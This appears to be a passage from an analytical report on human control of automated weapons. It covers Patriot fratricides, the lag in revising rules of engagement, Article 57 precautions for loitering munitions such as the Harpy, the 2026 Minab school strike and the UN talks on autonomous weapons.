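Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was accepting that the system can be wrong. It added oversight to engagement decisions, and instructors now use cases like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 the Army had not lengthened training much, and soldiers still moved on before they became really proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, similar incidents still happened, especially when events departed from the script.

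### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected safely. Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake. The incident was the most serious air-defence fratricide of 2026, and it apparently did not involve a ground battery.

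Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that early findings pointed to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18, who fired three missiles. According to the Journal's sources, cited in Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the F-15s hostile when they appeared on radar. Reuters could not verify the Journal's account, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. Kuwait opened its own investigation, but no final report appears to be public. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that the US Congressional Research Service listed all three as losses to friendly fire.

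If the early findings are right, a pilot fired all three missiles, so the incident is weak evidence about automatic weapons. But it resembles the loss of White's jet if somebody else had already declared the F-15s hostile, because the pilot was then acting on a classification he had not made.

### Whether nominal control has become normal

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode, 2021) presents a report by Bode and Tom Watts on 28 air-defence systems with automated or autonomous features. They argue that decades of developing, testing and using such systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control over particular uses of force. They think this has set a bad precedent, because states can claim human control even when the operator has very little to contribute. Bode and Watts cite an estimate that 89 states operate air-defence systems, so the precedent could spread widely.

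The Tornado shootdown is good evidence for Bode and Watts's account, because a human approved the shot and the approval made no difference. Later events fit their account less well. After the second shootdown, by which time three men had died, the Air Force put Patriot under much tighter human control and kept it there for at least fourteen years. Human control can therefore tighten in practice as well as loosen. Bode and Watts also rely partly on high-profile failures, which are a poor guide to how much operators contribute on an ordinary day.

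Defenders of these systems reply that they save lives. The nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged caused no deaths or damage among coalition forces, and a single missile can kill many people, as one had at Dhahran. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once.

The reply is a strong case for having Patriot in Iraq but a weaker defence of the rules it used there. None of the nine missiles was an anti-radiation missile, so the Army could have narrowed the criteria that led a crew to fire on the Tornado and still have stopped all nine. The F/A-18 is a harder case because the false track appeared to be a ballistic missile, the threat Patriot most needed to act on quickly. Making crews wait for confirmation might have saved White, but it would also have delayed their response to real missiles.

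## How fast rules of engagement are revised

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado in 2003, commanders took up to ten days to change how the batteries operated, and the change did not save the next aircraft. The fifth premise of the argument for advance judgment is that when the facts depart from a rule, someone can change the rule or stop the weapon in time. The relevant measure is the revision lag, the time from a change in the facts until a changed order takes effect in the weapon. During that time, people have to notice the change, decide what to do, and get the decision to the crew and into the software.

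### Who may restrict and who may permit

Under the SROE, tightening a rule is much quicker than loosening one. A commander at any level may restrict force that the Secretary of Defense has approved, and only has to notify the Secretary as soon as practicable. A commander who wants a permission that the rules reserve for a superior has to request it and wait for an answer.

Supplemental measures are numbered according to who can approve them. In the copy that the Department of Defense released, measures 001 to 099 need the Secretary's approval, though 024 to 099 were still reserved for future measures in 2005. Combatant commanders can approve 100 to 199, and subordinate commanders can approve most higher-numbered measures unless a superior withholds that authority. Censors removed nearly all the wording, but one surviving heading places a group of air-defence measures among those delegated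 to subordinates. An officer on the scene can therefore probably tighten some air-defence rules without seeking approval.

Senior leaders still make a few decisions themselves. Only the Secretary can approve an operation to intercept ships at sea. Only the President or the Secretary can authorise "collective self-defence", which means defending designated foreign forces, or foreign civilians and their property.

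It makes sense for restrictions to take effect faster, since an unauthorised attack is more likely to start a war than an unauthorised pause. But restricting air defence can get people killed. The Air Force took that risk when it stopped Patriot crews from firing without its approval. The SROE reduce this danger by exempting unit self-defence from the process, so a captain never needs a supplemental measure to shoot at a missile heading for the ship.

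### A request from the strait

Suppose the warship in the strait receives a report that the launchers on shore are now aimed at foreign tankers. The ship's doctrine statement would not cover a missile aimed at a tanker unless the crew widened the angle that counts as inbound. But the captain's orders allow defence only of the ship, and defending foreign tankers is collective self-defence, so the captain has to ask Washington for permission.

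The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* explains how such requests work. A military lawyer often drafts the message, with extensive input from the commander and staff, and it must include a reason why the existing rules are inadequate. One good reason is a mission that earlier planners "could not have foreseen". The message then goes up through each headquarters until it reaches one that can approve it, and any headquarters on the way can refuse it. Lawyers higher up may also reply that the unit already has the authority it wants.

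The handbook warns lawyers to be especially careful when requesting measures that need the President's or the Secretary's approval, because senior staff have already thought hard about them. A unit with an unforeseen problem must therefore persuade people who reasonably believe their rules already cover it.

Staff shortages can add to the delay. *Authorities* (2016), a paper from the American military's joint training directorate (Joint Staff J7), describes legal advisers as scarce and suggests planning which meetings they should attend. Civilian agencies may have nobody between their head office and their people in the field, so their representatives at a military headquarters may be unable to contribute without guidance from head office.

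Each commander may add restrictions to the rules passed down, so the rules that reach a unit may be narrower than those Washington approved. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* gives the example of a task force commander who receives rules that allow "unobserved indirect fire", which means shelling a target that no one on the friendly side can see, and decides to restrict it.

Units also have to know which rule is the latest. Each headquarters numbers its requests and approvals separately, so a reply to Request One may arrive as Approval Five. The rules may be "quite fluid" in the first days of an operation, and the handbook tells lawyers to check earlier messages for changes they missed. If soldiers carry the rules summarised on a card, it suggests printing new rules on a different colour of card and destroying the old cards, or dating every card. Soldiers don't read cards under fire, so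 they have to practise a new rule before it works properly.

To put a new rule into software, somebody has to rewrite the doctrine statement, test it on real tracks with firing disabled and get the captain's approval. Widening an angle might take under an hour. If the new rule covers only tankers from certain countries, and the combat system does not record a tanker's nationality in a form that a doctrine statement can use, engineers have to change the system. The lag then grows from hours to weeks or longer, unless the crew can apply the rule by hand.

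### Request, authorise, implement

NATO splits the process into three messages, which request, authorise and implement a rule. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides a public model of the same three steps, but it is a guide for any group of countries, not NATO's own text. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* also helps states draft national and multinational rules.

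The Sanremo handbook's sample messages concern a fictional naval force enforcing UN sanctions. A neighbouring country, Bravo, harasses the force's ships and lets smugglers use its waters. The commander at sea requests two new rules, one allowing force against anyone who forcibly interferes with the mission and the other allowing ships to enter Bravo's territorial sea. The superior commander authorises the first but refuses the second, because the UN Secretary-General has diplomatic action pending. The commander at sea then sends the ships an implementation message. Such a message can add restrictions or withhold a rule that superiors have authorised.

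Every message repeats the full list of rules in force, so a commander only has to keep the latest one, but copying the list can introduce mistakes. The opening paragraph of the handbook's sample authorisation lists rule 20C as authorised, although the new rule is 20D and 20C was already in force. An officer would notice the mistake from the rest of the message, but a program that took its instructions from the opening paragraph would miss the new rule.

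Message formats also differ between systems. In the Sanremo format, the fourth paragraph lists earlier rules that remain in force. One sample message in the SROE concerns a border war between two fictional countries. Its fourth paragraph repeats an order to stay 50 nautical miles from their coasts, but according to the remarks at the end, that order no longer applies. A coalition officer who read the American message as if it followed the Sanremo format would think the order was still in force.

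The larger difference is what a unit may do while it waits for an answer. The SROE are permissive, so an American commander may generally use any lawful weapon or tactic that no superior has restricted, whereas under Cole and colleagues' Sanremo Handbook a commander has no authority beyond self-defence for anything the rules do not mention. Neither approach makes revision faster. If new facts make a weapon too dangerous to use, an American unit may keep using it until somebody notices and restricts it. A unit under the Sanremo approach has to do without an unlisted weapon until permission arrives, even if new facts make that weapon necessary. The restrictive approach seems safer for an autonomous weapon sent out to hunt targets, but the choice makes little difference to a ship's missile defence, which falls under self-defence in both.

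### Changing the weapon-control status

An air-defence commander can move a whole force from weapons tight to weapons hold with one radio call, because the commander is choosing among three existing settings that crews have already learned. No setting means "tight, but protect the tanker as well", so the captain in the strait cannot solve the problem this way.

Even an order issued quickly has to reach the crew and be understood. The officers on the Stark disagreed about which state of alert they were in, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could reach its headquarters only by relay. A new status also does not necessarily change the software. Suppose the air-defence commander orders weapons hold because friendly jets are returning. If the doctrine statement from the earlier example is still active, the jet with the broken transponder will still meet its conditions. Someone on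 the ship has to realise that the order affects the statement and switch the statement off, or turn the ship's firing key to red.

### Revisions with public dates

Wartime revisions are hard to date from outside. Under the SROE, a supplemental measure's number and its meaning are each unclassified, but staff must classify any message that puts the two together. The table gives three changes whose approximate timing is public.

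| What prompted the change | What changed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi missiles hit USS Stark, 17 May 1987 | New warning notice to pilots in September 1987, as part of a wider revision of the rules | About 4 months |
| A Patriot shot down a British Tornado, 23 March 2003 | Batteries kept their launchers on standby by 2 April 2003 | 10 days at most |
| The Pentagon created Northern Command, October 2002 | New edition of the SROE, 13 June 2005 | 2 years and 8 months |

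Three cases are far too few to average meaningfully, and they are different kinds of change. The standby order was an operating instruction within one theatre, so commanders there could issue it quickly. The SROE cover every American operation abroad, and the 2005 edition listed the creation of Northern Command as only one of several reasons for the update.

The permanent rules change slowly. Editions appeared in 1994, 2000 and 2005. The released copy of the 2005 edition, which the Joint Staff certified as current in June 2008, has a blank form for recording amendments. That edition was still current in 2020. The Pentagon did not mention a successor when it released the text in 2023, but this is weak evidence that the edition was still current then, since agencies also release superseded documents.

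A slow-changing foundation isn't necessarily a problem, because supplemental measures exist to adapt it. But the first two intervals in the table are shorter than the true revision lag, because they start with a disaster rather than when the facts changed. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the war with Iraq from its first day, but nobody acted on that until after two airmen had died.

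### Engagements under an outdated order

The harm from a slow revision depends on how much fighting happens in the meantime. If $L$ is the revision lag and $r$ is the rate of engagements, the number of engagements under an outdated order is

$$N = L \times r$$

If it takes four hours to replace an outdated order, a force that fights one engagement an hour will fight 4 under that order, and a force that fights 120 an hour will fight 480. Few warships could fire that many interceptors alone, so the higher rate is more plausible for a fleet or a large group of drones.

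Real rates have often been far lower. By Hawley's count, Patriot made 11 engagements in about 30 days in 2003, or roughly one every 65 hours. At that rate, between three and four engagements occur during a ten-day revision of the rules. At 120 engagements an hour, a headquarters would have to finish the revision in two minutes, about 7,000 times faster, to keep the number at four.

An outdated order leads to a mistake only when the new facts matter to the engagement. If they matter in one case out of 20, the 480 engagements will include about 24 mistakes, and the 4 will probably include none.

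The formula also treats the lag as fixed, although people sometimes discover that a rule has failed only by seeing its mistakes. Suppose that one engagement in 20 goes wrong and that commanders suspect the rule only after two errors. On average, that takes 40 engagements at any rate of fighting, which is 40 hours at one engagement an hour but 20 minutes at 120 an hour. If changing the rule then takes another 3 hours and 40 minutes, the slower force fights about 44 engagements before the change and the faster force fights about 480. The faster force's total is still 11 times as large, but with a fixed lag it would be 120 times as large.

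These totals matter less when people apply the rules. The SROE state that supplemental measures should give commanders enough of the underlying policy to handle unforeseen situations that need an immediate response, and that ROE "can never substitute for their sound judgment". Cole and colleagues suggest that political leaders add a plain-language account of their aims, so that commanders can respond sensibly as events develop. Both approaches depend on someone using judgment until new orders arrive. A crew that hears of a ceasefire on the radio can hold fire for the four hours before the formal order arrives. In automatic mode, a weapon system following a doctrine statement will keep firing at whatever meets the statement's conditions, so the force is exposed to the full lag.

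### Delegated and dormant rules

Superiors can shorten the lag by letting officers nearer the fighting decide. They can also approve a rule in advance and keep it inactive until it is needed. In the Sanremo system, a superior "retains" an authorised rule, and ships may use it only once a named commander activates it. The commander gives this approval by the quickest suitable means and confirms it formally. The approval can cover a single case, or a set period, area or mission.

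The next table compares these methods for one invented rule change, with illustrative times in minutes. The last column assumes the crew has already written and tested a doctrine statement for the dormant rule.

| Step | Ordinary request | Delegated | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the facts have changed | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Drafting the request | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Sending it up and getting a decision | 105 | 5 | 5 |
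| Passing the approval down | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Changing and testing the software | 45 | 45 | 1 |
| Total | 240 | 70 | 26 |
| Engagements meanwhile, at 120 an hour | 480 | 140 | 52 |

Delegation saves most of the time spent on messages, and preparing the software in advance saves nearly all of the software time. The 20 minutes for noticing are the same in every column and account for 40 engagements. Changing who holds authority will not shorten that delay, though better sensors or more people watching might.

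Delegation weakens political control because officers at sea know less about diplomacy. In the Sanremo example, the commander at sea had good military reasons to enter Bravo's waters and stop the smugglers. If superiors had delegated that decision, the ships might have gone in while the Secretary-General was trying to settle the matter. The refusal took time, but it was the one step at which someone who knew about the talks could intervene. Under delegation, political leaders would learn of the decision afterwards and could only prevent similar decisions in future.

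It is sometimes better to put the people who hold different powers in one headquarters. Joint Staff J7 quotes a study of an American task force that tracks smugglers, in which military officers work beside agencies that can make arrests. The task force does not have to ask "mother may I" because someone there usually has the necessary authority. Political leaders give up less control this way, because each agency uses only the powers it already had. The method is less useful when only one person holds the power. For collective self-defence, that person is the Secretary of Defense, who cannot be in every headquarters.

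Dormant rules preserve more control than full delegation, and how senior the person activating them must be can depend on the stakes. In the sample rules, the commander at sea can activate disabling fire, which is meant to stop a ship without sinking it, but must call the superior commander about boarding a ship that refuses to cooperate. But the approval can become outdated while the rule lies dormant. Ministers who approved disabling fire in March may have opened negotiations by June, and the officer who activates the rule may not know. Regular review would catch this if the reviewers knew about both the negotiations and the rule.

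Someone also has to write a dormant rule before anyone can activate it. The Secretary could authorise the defence of foreign tankers before the ship sailed, to take effect if the regional commander learned of a threat to them, because an attack on tankers is easy to imagine. Rule-writers can't do this for a situation they haven't imagined, so the fifth premise depends heavily on the third, that they can foresee what matters. The fastest revisions are choices between existing rules. If an unforeseen situation calls for a new permission, the request has to go back up the slow route.

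An enemy can make such situations more common. Valentine (2025), in *How Low Can You Go?*, describes tactics that exploit loopholes and ambiguities in an opponent's ROE to slow its decisions. Her examples include Russia's "little green men" in Ukraine, soldiers without insignia whom Russia could deny sending. Units take longer to identify such soldiers and hesitate to act. An enemy that learned which permissions only the Secretary can grant could choose attacks that units need one of those permissions to answer, then act during the hours it takes to arrive.

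## Distance in time and space between the decision and the attack

A headquarters can learn to change its orders faster, but a new order does not affect a weapon that is already in the air and cannot receive it. The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries has advertised as "fire and forget", appears to be of this kind. It is a loitering munition, a missile that patrols an area until it finds something to attack. A crew launches it from a vehicle behind the battle zone, and it flies to the target area, searches for enemy radar emissions and attacks a radar that it detects. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, points out that the last human decision is to launch the missile, not to attack a particular radar. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes a description of a newer model, the Harpy NG, which can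 stay in the air for up to nine hours.

The manufacturer disputed this description in 2015, telling Saxon that there is always "a man-in-the-loop" when its weapons acquire targets and that its current systems had no loitering mode. But its publicity described the Harpy as loitering for many hours and attacking radars autonomously, which Saxon takes as evidence that the technology had existed for years. The examples here follow the publicity's description of the Harpy.

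In the strait, twelve minutes separated the captain's last decision from the launch, and the missile had to come to the ship. Someone who launches a Harpy may be deciding nine hours before it strikes, and knows only the district it will strike in. The law of war sets no maximum interval between a decision and an attack, but it requires precautions, and some of them are hard to take from that far away in time and space.

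### The duties in Article 57

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions. Suppose a commander launches a Harpy NG at 06:00 to search a district for air-defence radars until 15:00. The main duties would apply like this:

- Constant care: armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including those that involve no attack. This covers the Harpy's flight to the district as well as its search.
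- Verifying the target: those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is not civilian or specially protected, as a hospital is. At 06:00 the commander can check that the enemy has radars in the district and that no civilian equipment there emits similar signals. Nobody can check the particular radar, because nobody knows which one the Harpy will find.
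- Choosing means that limit harm: the attacker must take all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and tactics to avoid or minimise civilian harm. The commander might shorten the search, narrow the area, or wait for a drone to locate a radar and then aim an ordinary missile at it.
- Refraining from excessive attacks: the proportionality rule, which forbids excessive civilian harm, applies to the decision to launch. The commander therefore has to estimate that harm for every place in the district where a radar might be.
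- Cancelling or suspending: the attacker must call off an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If a radar crew parks its truck beside a hospital at 11:00, somebody has to find out and be able to stop the Harpy.

The article also requires a warning to civilians when circumstances permit, but a commander could hardly warn the residents without the radar crews hearing and switching off their radars. When several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least, but a Harpy's target depends on which radar is transmitting.

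These duties are weaker than they look, because most of them extend only to what is feasible. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites the usual definition of feasible, which is what is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time. The duty to cancel an attack depends on what becomes apparent, and little becomes apparent to a commander who cannot see the district. The article should still not be read as rewarding a commander for choosing a weapon that cannot report back. The best argument against that reading is the duty to choose means of attack that limit harm. Giving up the power to cancel is part of choosing the weapon, so the commander ought to have a good reason for it.

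The United States has never ratified the protocol, but Jensen treats its precautions in attack as customary law, which also binds states outside the protocol. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that law-of-war treaties "do not seek to enhance 'human control' as such". Ney thought human control could help protect civilians but should not be an end in itself. Under Directive 3000.09, the legal duties still fall on the people who use a weapon, so a commander can breach those duties by launching a weapon into the wrong district.

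### Where one attack begins and ends

Most of the duties in Article 57 apply to an "attack", which the protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. The definition does not specify when an attack begins or ends, which matters much more for a weapon that searches for nine hours than for a rifle shot. Boulanin and colleagues set out several possible starting points. The table applies them to the Harpy, using invented times.

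| The attack begins when | Time | Consequence for the commander |
|---|---|---|
| A person activates the weapon | 06:00 | Must assess the whole district for the whole nine hours before launch |
| The weapon starts searching | 06:40 | Much the same, but can use information that arrives during the flight if the missile can still receive orders |
| The weapon detects a possible target | 10:15 | No longer involved unless someone is supervising |
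| The weapon selects that target | 10:16 | No longer involved unless someone is supervising |

The law on landmines supports treating an attack as starting early. A 1996 protocol on mines and booby traps prohibits their indiscriminate "use" and counts placing one as using it, so the person who lays a mine must consider civilians when laying it rather than when somebody steps on it. Boulanin and colleagues think activating an autonomous weapon is probably the closest equivalent to placing a mine. They allow a possible exception for weapons that people activate outside the target area and that begin searching only when they arrive, a description that fits the Harpy.

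The United States said at the UN talks in 2019 that the "mere activation" of a weapon might not be an attack, and that firing it might be only part of one. This makes sense for the ship in the strait. If activation began an attack, the captain would have started one by switching modes before there was anything to shoot at, and it would have continued until somebody switched back. For the Harpy, though, the American view could mean that the last human decision comes before the attack begins. Article 57 would still cover the commander because it applies to "those who plan" an attack, but it would then require the commander to plan for an attack without knowing its time or target.

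When an attack ends also matters, because a new attack presumably needs a new assessment and a resumed one may not. An attack by an autonomous weapon might end when somebody deactivates the weapon, or when the weapon runs out of ammunition or stops searching. If the user changes the target profile during an attack, that might count as starting a new one.

Whether a strike is lawful can depend on how much counts as a single attack. Suppose the commander launches twelve Harpies. Eleven find radars in open country, and the twelfth finds one beside a block of flats, where the explosion will kill ten people. If the launch was one attack, the commander may weigh the ten deaths against the loss of twelve radars. If it was twelve attacks, the commander must weigh them against the loss of one radar, and they are much more likely to be excessive. In towns, the protocol forbids an attacker to treat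 several clearly separate objectives among civilians as one. Boulanin and colleagues consider it unsettled whether that rule prevents a user from programming one weapon to attack several separate targets without further authorisation.

### Whether the precautions need a human

Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues that Article 57 requires a particular analysis but doesn't require a human to do it. On this view, a state may field a weapon that verifies targets and weighs civilian harm by itself, if it does so well enough. He wants to judge such weapons by the "best application possible" of the law, which may one day be better than any human could manage. He leaves open whether technology will get that far.

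Jensen argues that the words "those who plan or decide upon an attack" apply to every level of command, and that responsibility extends to the people who develop and approve weapons. He is answering critics who infer from the phrase that a weapon which picks its own targets leaves nobody accountable. The drafting history supports his reading. At the conference that negotiated the protocol, the Swiss delegation complained that the ambiguous wording might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. Most delegations kept the wording because they wanted one provision that also covered close combat.

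Jensen's reading makes the commander who launches a Harpy answerable for what it hits. But the same sentence of Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. If the commander is one of them, the commander has that duty. Jensen could reply that choosing a machine that verifies well is a way to fulfil it. That works only if the machine can detect what matters, and a radar-seeking missile cannot detect whether the radar is next to a hospital.

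Jensen's best example comes from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot takes off to bomb an enemy position that a targeting cell, including a lawyer, has already reviewed. Bad weather hides the target, so the pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance, and never gathers intelligence or analyzes whether the attack is legal. Armed forces routinely attack this way. Saxon similarly describes pilots who check that their bombs hold the right coordinates and then simply drop them.

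The pilot's case shows that the person who releases a weapon need not be the one who takes the precautions. But the targeting cell had looked at that particular position and approved it, whereas nobody has looked at the radar that the Harpy will find. The case therefore does not show that a particular target can be attacked without anyone taking precautions for it.

On the duty to cancel an attack, Jensen cites Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who observe that people have been unable to recall their weapons since someone first threw a rock in anger. But a rock is in the air for only a few seconds, and very little can change in that time. Jensen nevertheless says that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on evidence they receive from outside or gather themselves. A loitering missile with no radio link and a sensor that detects only radars would have trouble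 meeting that requirement, although his article mentions one such missile, the Harpy NG, without objecting to it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross reads the same rules as requiring context-specific judgments by the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Greece and Germany have also said at the UN talks that the law requires some human control. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian gives a practical reason to doubt that a machine could make these judgments. Terms such as "excessive" are vague, perhaps on purpose, so that commanders can use their judgment and defend it afterwards. A system needs precisely labelled examples to learn to apply such a term, and he suspects that such precise labels are almost impossible.

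Boulanin and colleagues trace the disagreement to two views of what the law of war is for. On the first, it regulates only effects, so armed forces may use any mix of people and machines that produces lawful results. On the second, it also requires people to evaluate and judge, so some human involvement is necessary even when a machine would get the same result. They find no general answer in the existing rules. Even on the first view, somebody has to foresee the effects, and they think a weapon whose effects nobody can sufficiently foresee would most likely be unlawful. Both sides therefore have a reason to care how long and how widely a weapon searches.

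### Limits on duration, area and targets

No treaty sets a limit in hours or square kilometres, and by 2021 states had not taken detailed positions on either. The prevailing view at the UN talks was that the limits depend on the surroundings. A person may decide earlier about an empty, static area than about a busy town, where new events are more likely to make the assessment out of date. The chair summed up the 2020 discussions by saying that human judgment had to be "reasonably temporally proximate" to an attack to remain valid.

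Some states go further and read "constant care" as indirectly requiring someone to supervise the weapon throughout, with the means to stop it. Others say precautions are required only to the extent feasible at the time. Neither position helps much without agreement on when the attack takes place, because "at the time" could mean at launch or when the weapon reaches its target.

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) worry that autonomy puts more distance "in time, space and understanding" between a decision to use force and its consequences. They want users to be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects, and propose the same three kinds of control as UNIDIR. Before launch, users can restrict the weapon's kinds of target and how long and over what area it searches, and make sure there is a way to deactivate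 it. They can also send it only where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out while it operates.

Limits on a weapon's duration and area of operation address the fear that kept the loitering missile LOCAAS out of service. Directive 3000.09 also calls for such limits but leaves the specific values to commanders and operators.

The Red Cross would restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as a military base. A school that an army has taken over as a headquarters is a lawful target only because of its use, and it stops being one when the soldiers leave. A judgment about the base is therefore likely to stay correct for longer than one about the school. Some states take a much looser approach and presume that anyone or anything inside a defined zone of heavy fighting, a "kill box", is a lawful target. That makes rules easier to write in advance, but it assumes that all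 civilians have left and will not come back.

The Red Cross also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A ship's missile defence could comply if it fires only at missiles, and so could a Harpy if its users can predict what it will find.

### How quickly an assessment goes stale

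A simple model gives a rough idea of how fast an advance assessment loses its value. Suppose the facts that matter about a site change at random, on average once every $\tau$ hours. The chance that at least one change has happened $t$ hours after the last check is

$$P = 1 - e^{-t/\tau}$$

If the weapon's area contains $n$ such sites that change independently, the exponent becomes $-nt/\tau$. The table uses an illustrative $\tau$ of 48 hours.

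| Hours since the last check | One site | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 10% |
| 6 | 12% | 71% |
| 9 | 17% | 85% |
| 72 | 78% | Over 99% |

In this model, risk increases with area in the same way as it does with time. Searching twelve sites for half an hour carries the same risk as searching one site for six hours. A commander who would accept a 5 per cent chance of a relevant change could allow about two and a half hours for one site, but only 15 minutes for ten.

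The chance that the facts have changed grows from the time somebody last checked them, which may be long before the commander decides. If the information about a single site was already 12 hours old when the Harpy took off at 06:00, it will be 21 hours old by 15:00, and the chance of a change will be 35 per cent instead of 17. Delaying the decision until the last minute therefore helps very little if the commander relies on old information.

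In the model, changes are equally likely at every hour, but in practice they seldom are. Schools fill in the morning and empty in the afternoon, and people flee or return when the fighting shifts. A commander who knows these patterns can predict changes better than the formula can. Relying on a peacetime average may give far worse predictions on the first day of a war.

Sites in the same area do not change independently either. If the authorities order an evacuation and people shelter in ten public buildings, all ten assessments become wrong at once. The formula would overstate the chance that at least one site has changed but understate how many assessments are wrong when any are. An enemy can also change the facts on purpose, for example by moving a radar next to a hospital after hearing that Harpies are overhead.

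A change in circumstances after the decision does not always make an attack unlawful, and some changes are temporary. The weapon may also detect some changes. A Harpy will not home in on a radar that has been switched off, but its sensor cannot detect a crowd that has gathered beside a radar that is still on.

The 48-hour figure would also be badly wrong for many sites. A mobile launcher may move several times a day, while a building may keep the same use for decades. If a building changes use once in 20 years on average, the chance that its record is out of date is about 5 per cent after one year and 39 per cent after ten. Planners can safely give such a building a low priority for rechecking in any one week, but they cannot safely keep doing so for ten years.

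### The school at Minab

Planners may have left a building unchecked for too long before an American strike in Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children, though counts differ.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible for the strike, and that it was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would need for a conviction. The mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at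 the site without adequately verifying it, and had failed to update its targeting information or confirm that the building was a military objective. It called this reckless, and found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

The United States does not appear to have published its own findings. In June, President Trump said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Pentagon official said in mid-October that the investigation was still under way, although other officials said it had been nearly complete for several months.

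Press accounts of the American inquiry go further, but they rest on unnamed officials and remain unconfirmed. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the site had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. Satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound by about 2017. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a separate system from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites CNN's sources as saying that the targeting system had flagged some of the Iranian records as out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway to save time.

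If these accounts are right, the important interval was the roughly nine years between the building of the walls and the strike, and launching the missiles an hour after the decision instead of a day later would not have helped. The UN mission's account differs a little, since a report that a commander was present would have been more recent than the database entry. Both accounts may be true, because planners who already believed the building was military would have had less reason to question such a report.

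Neither account suggests that an autonomous weapon chose the school. The weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly to targets that people have selected. Pentagon staff had used Maven, an AI platform that combines intelligence from many sources, and some reportedly expected it to catch outdated information. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack. People had time to check this target but, according to the mission's findings, did not check it properly. A human decision before each strike is therefore not enough to meet the duty to verify.

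Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, also cites CNN's report that analysts updated the records of mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed ones largely unverified. Mobile sites change fastest, so this order makes sense when every record is recent, but not when much of the information is more than ten years old, as it reportedly was. A missile aimed at a mobile launcher's old position often hits an empty field, while one aimed at a building based on an outdated record hits the people who have since moved in.

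American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If even 1 per cent of 1,000 target records were wrong in a way that mattered, ten strikes would hit the wrong place. The same calculation would apply to a target list stored in an autonomous weapon, but nobody would look at the entries again before the weapon used them.

### The UN talks after November 2026

States have spent more than ten years discussing rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States agreed instead to give a group of governmental experts up to two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews reports.

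The experts can build on elements of a possible instrument that they had agreed on before the conference, though they had not agreed on its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding agreement was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross called the conference's outcome a missed opportunity.

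The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed formal negotiations but failed to get them. Diplomats said that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

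Support is wider outside the convention. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Some observers and former military officials now suggest that governments prepare to negotiate in another forum, where no single country could veto the text. A treaty made that way could limit how long and how widely a weapon may search, but it would not bind countries that refused to sign it.

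## Systems that satisfy the letter of the rules and defeat their purpose

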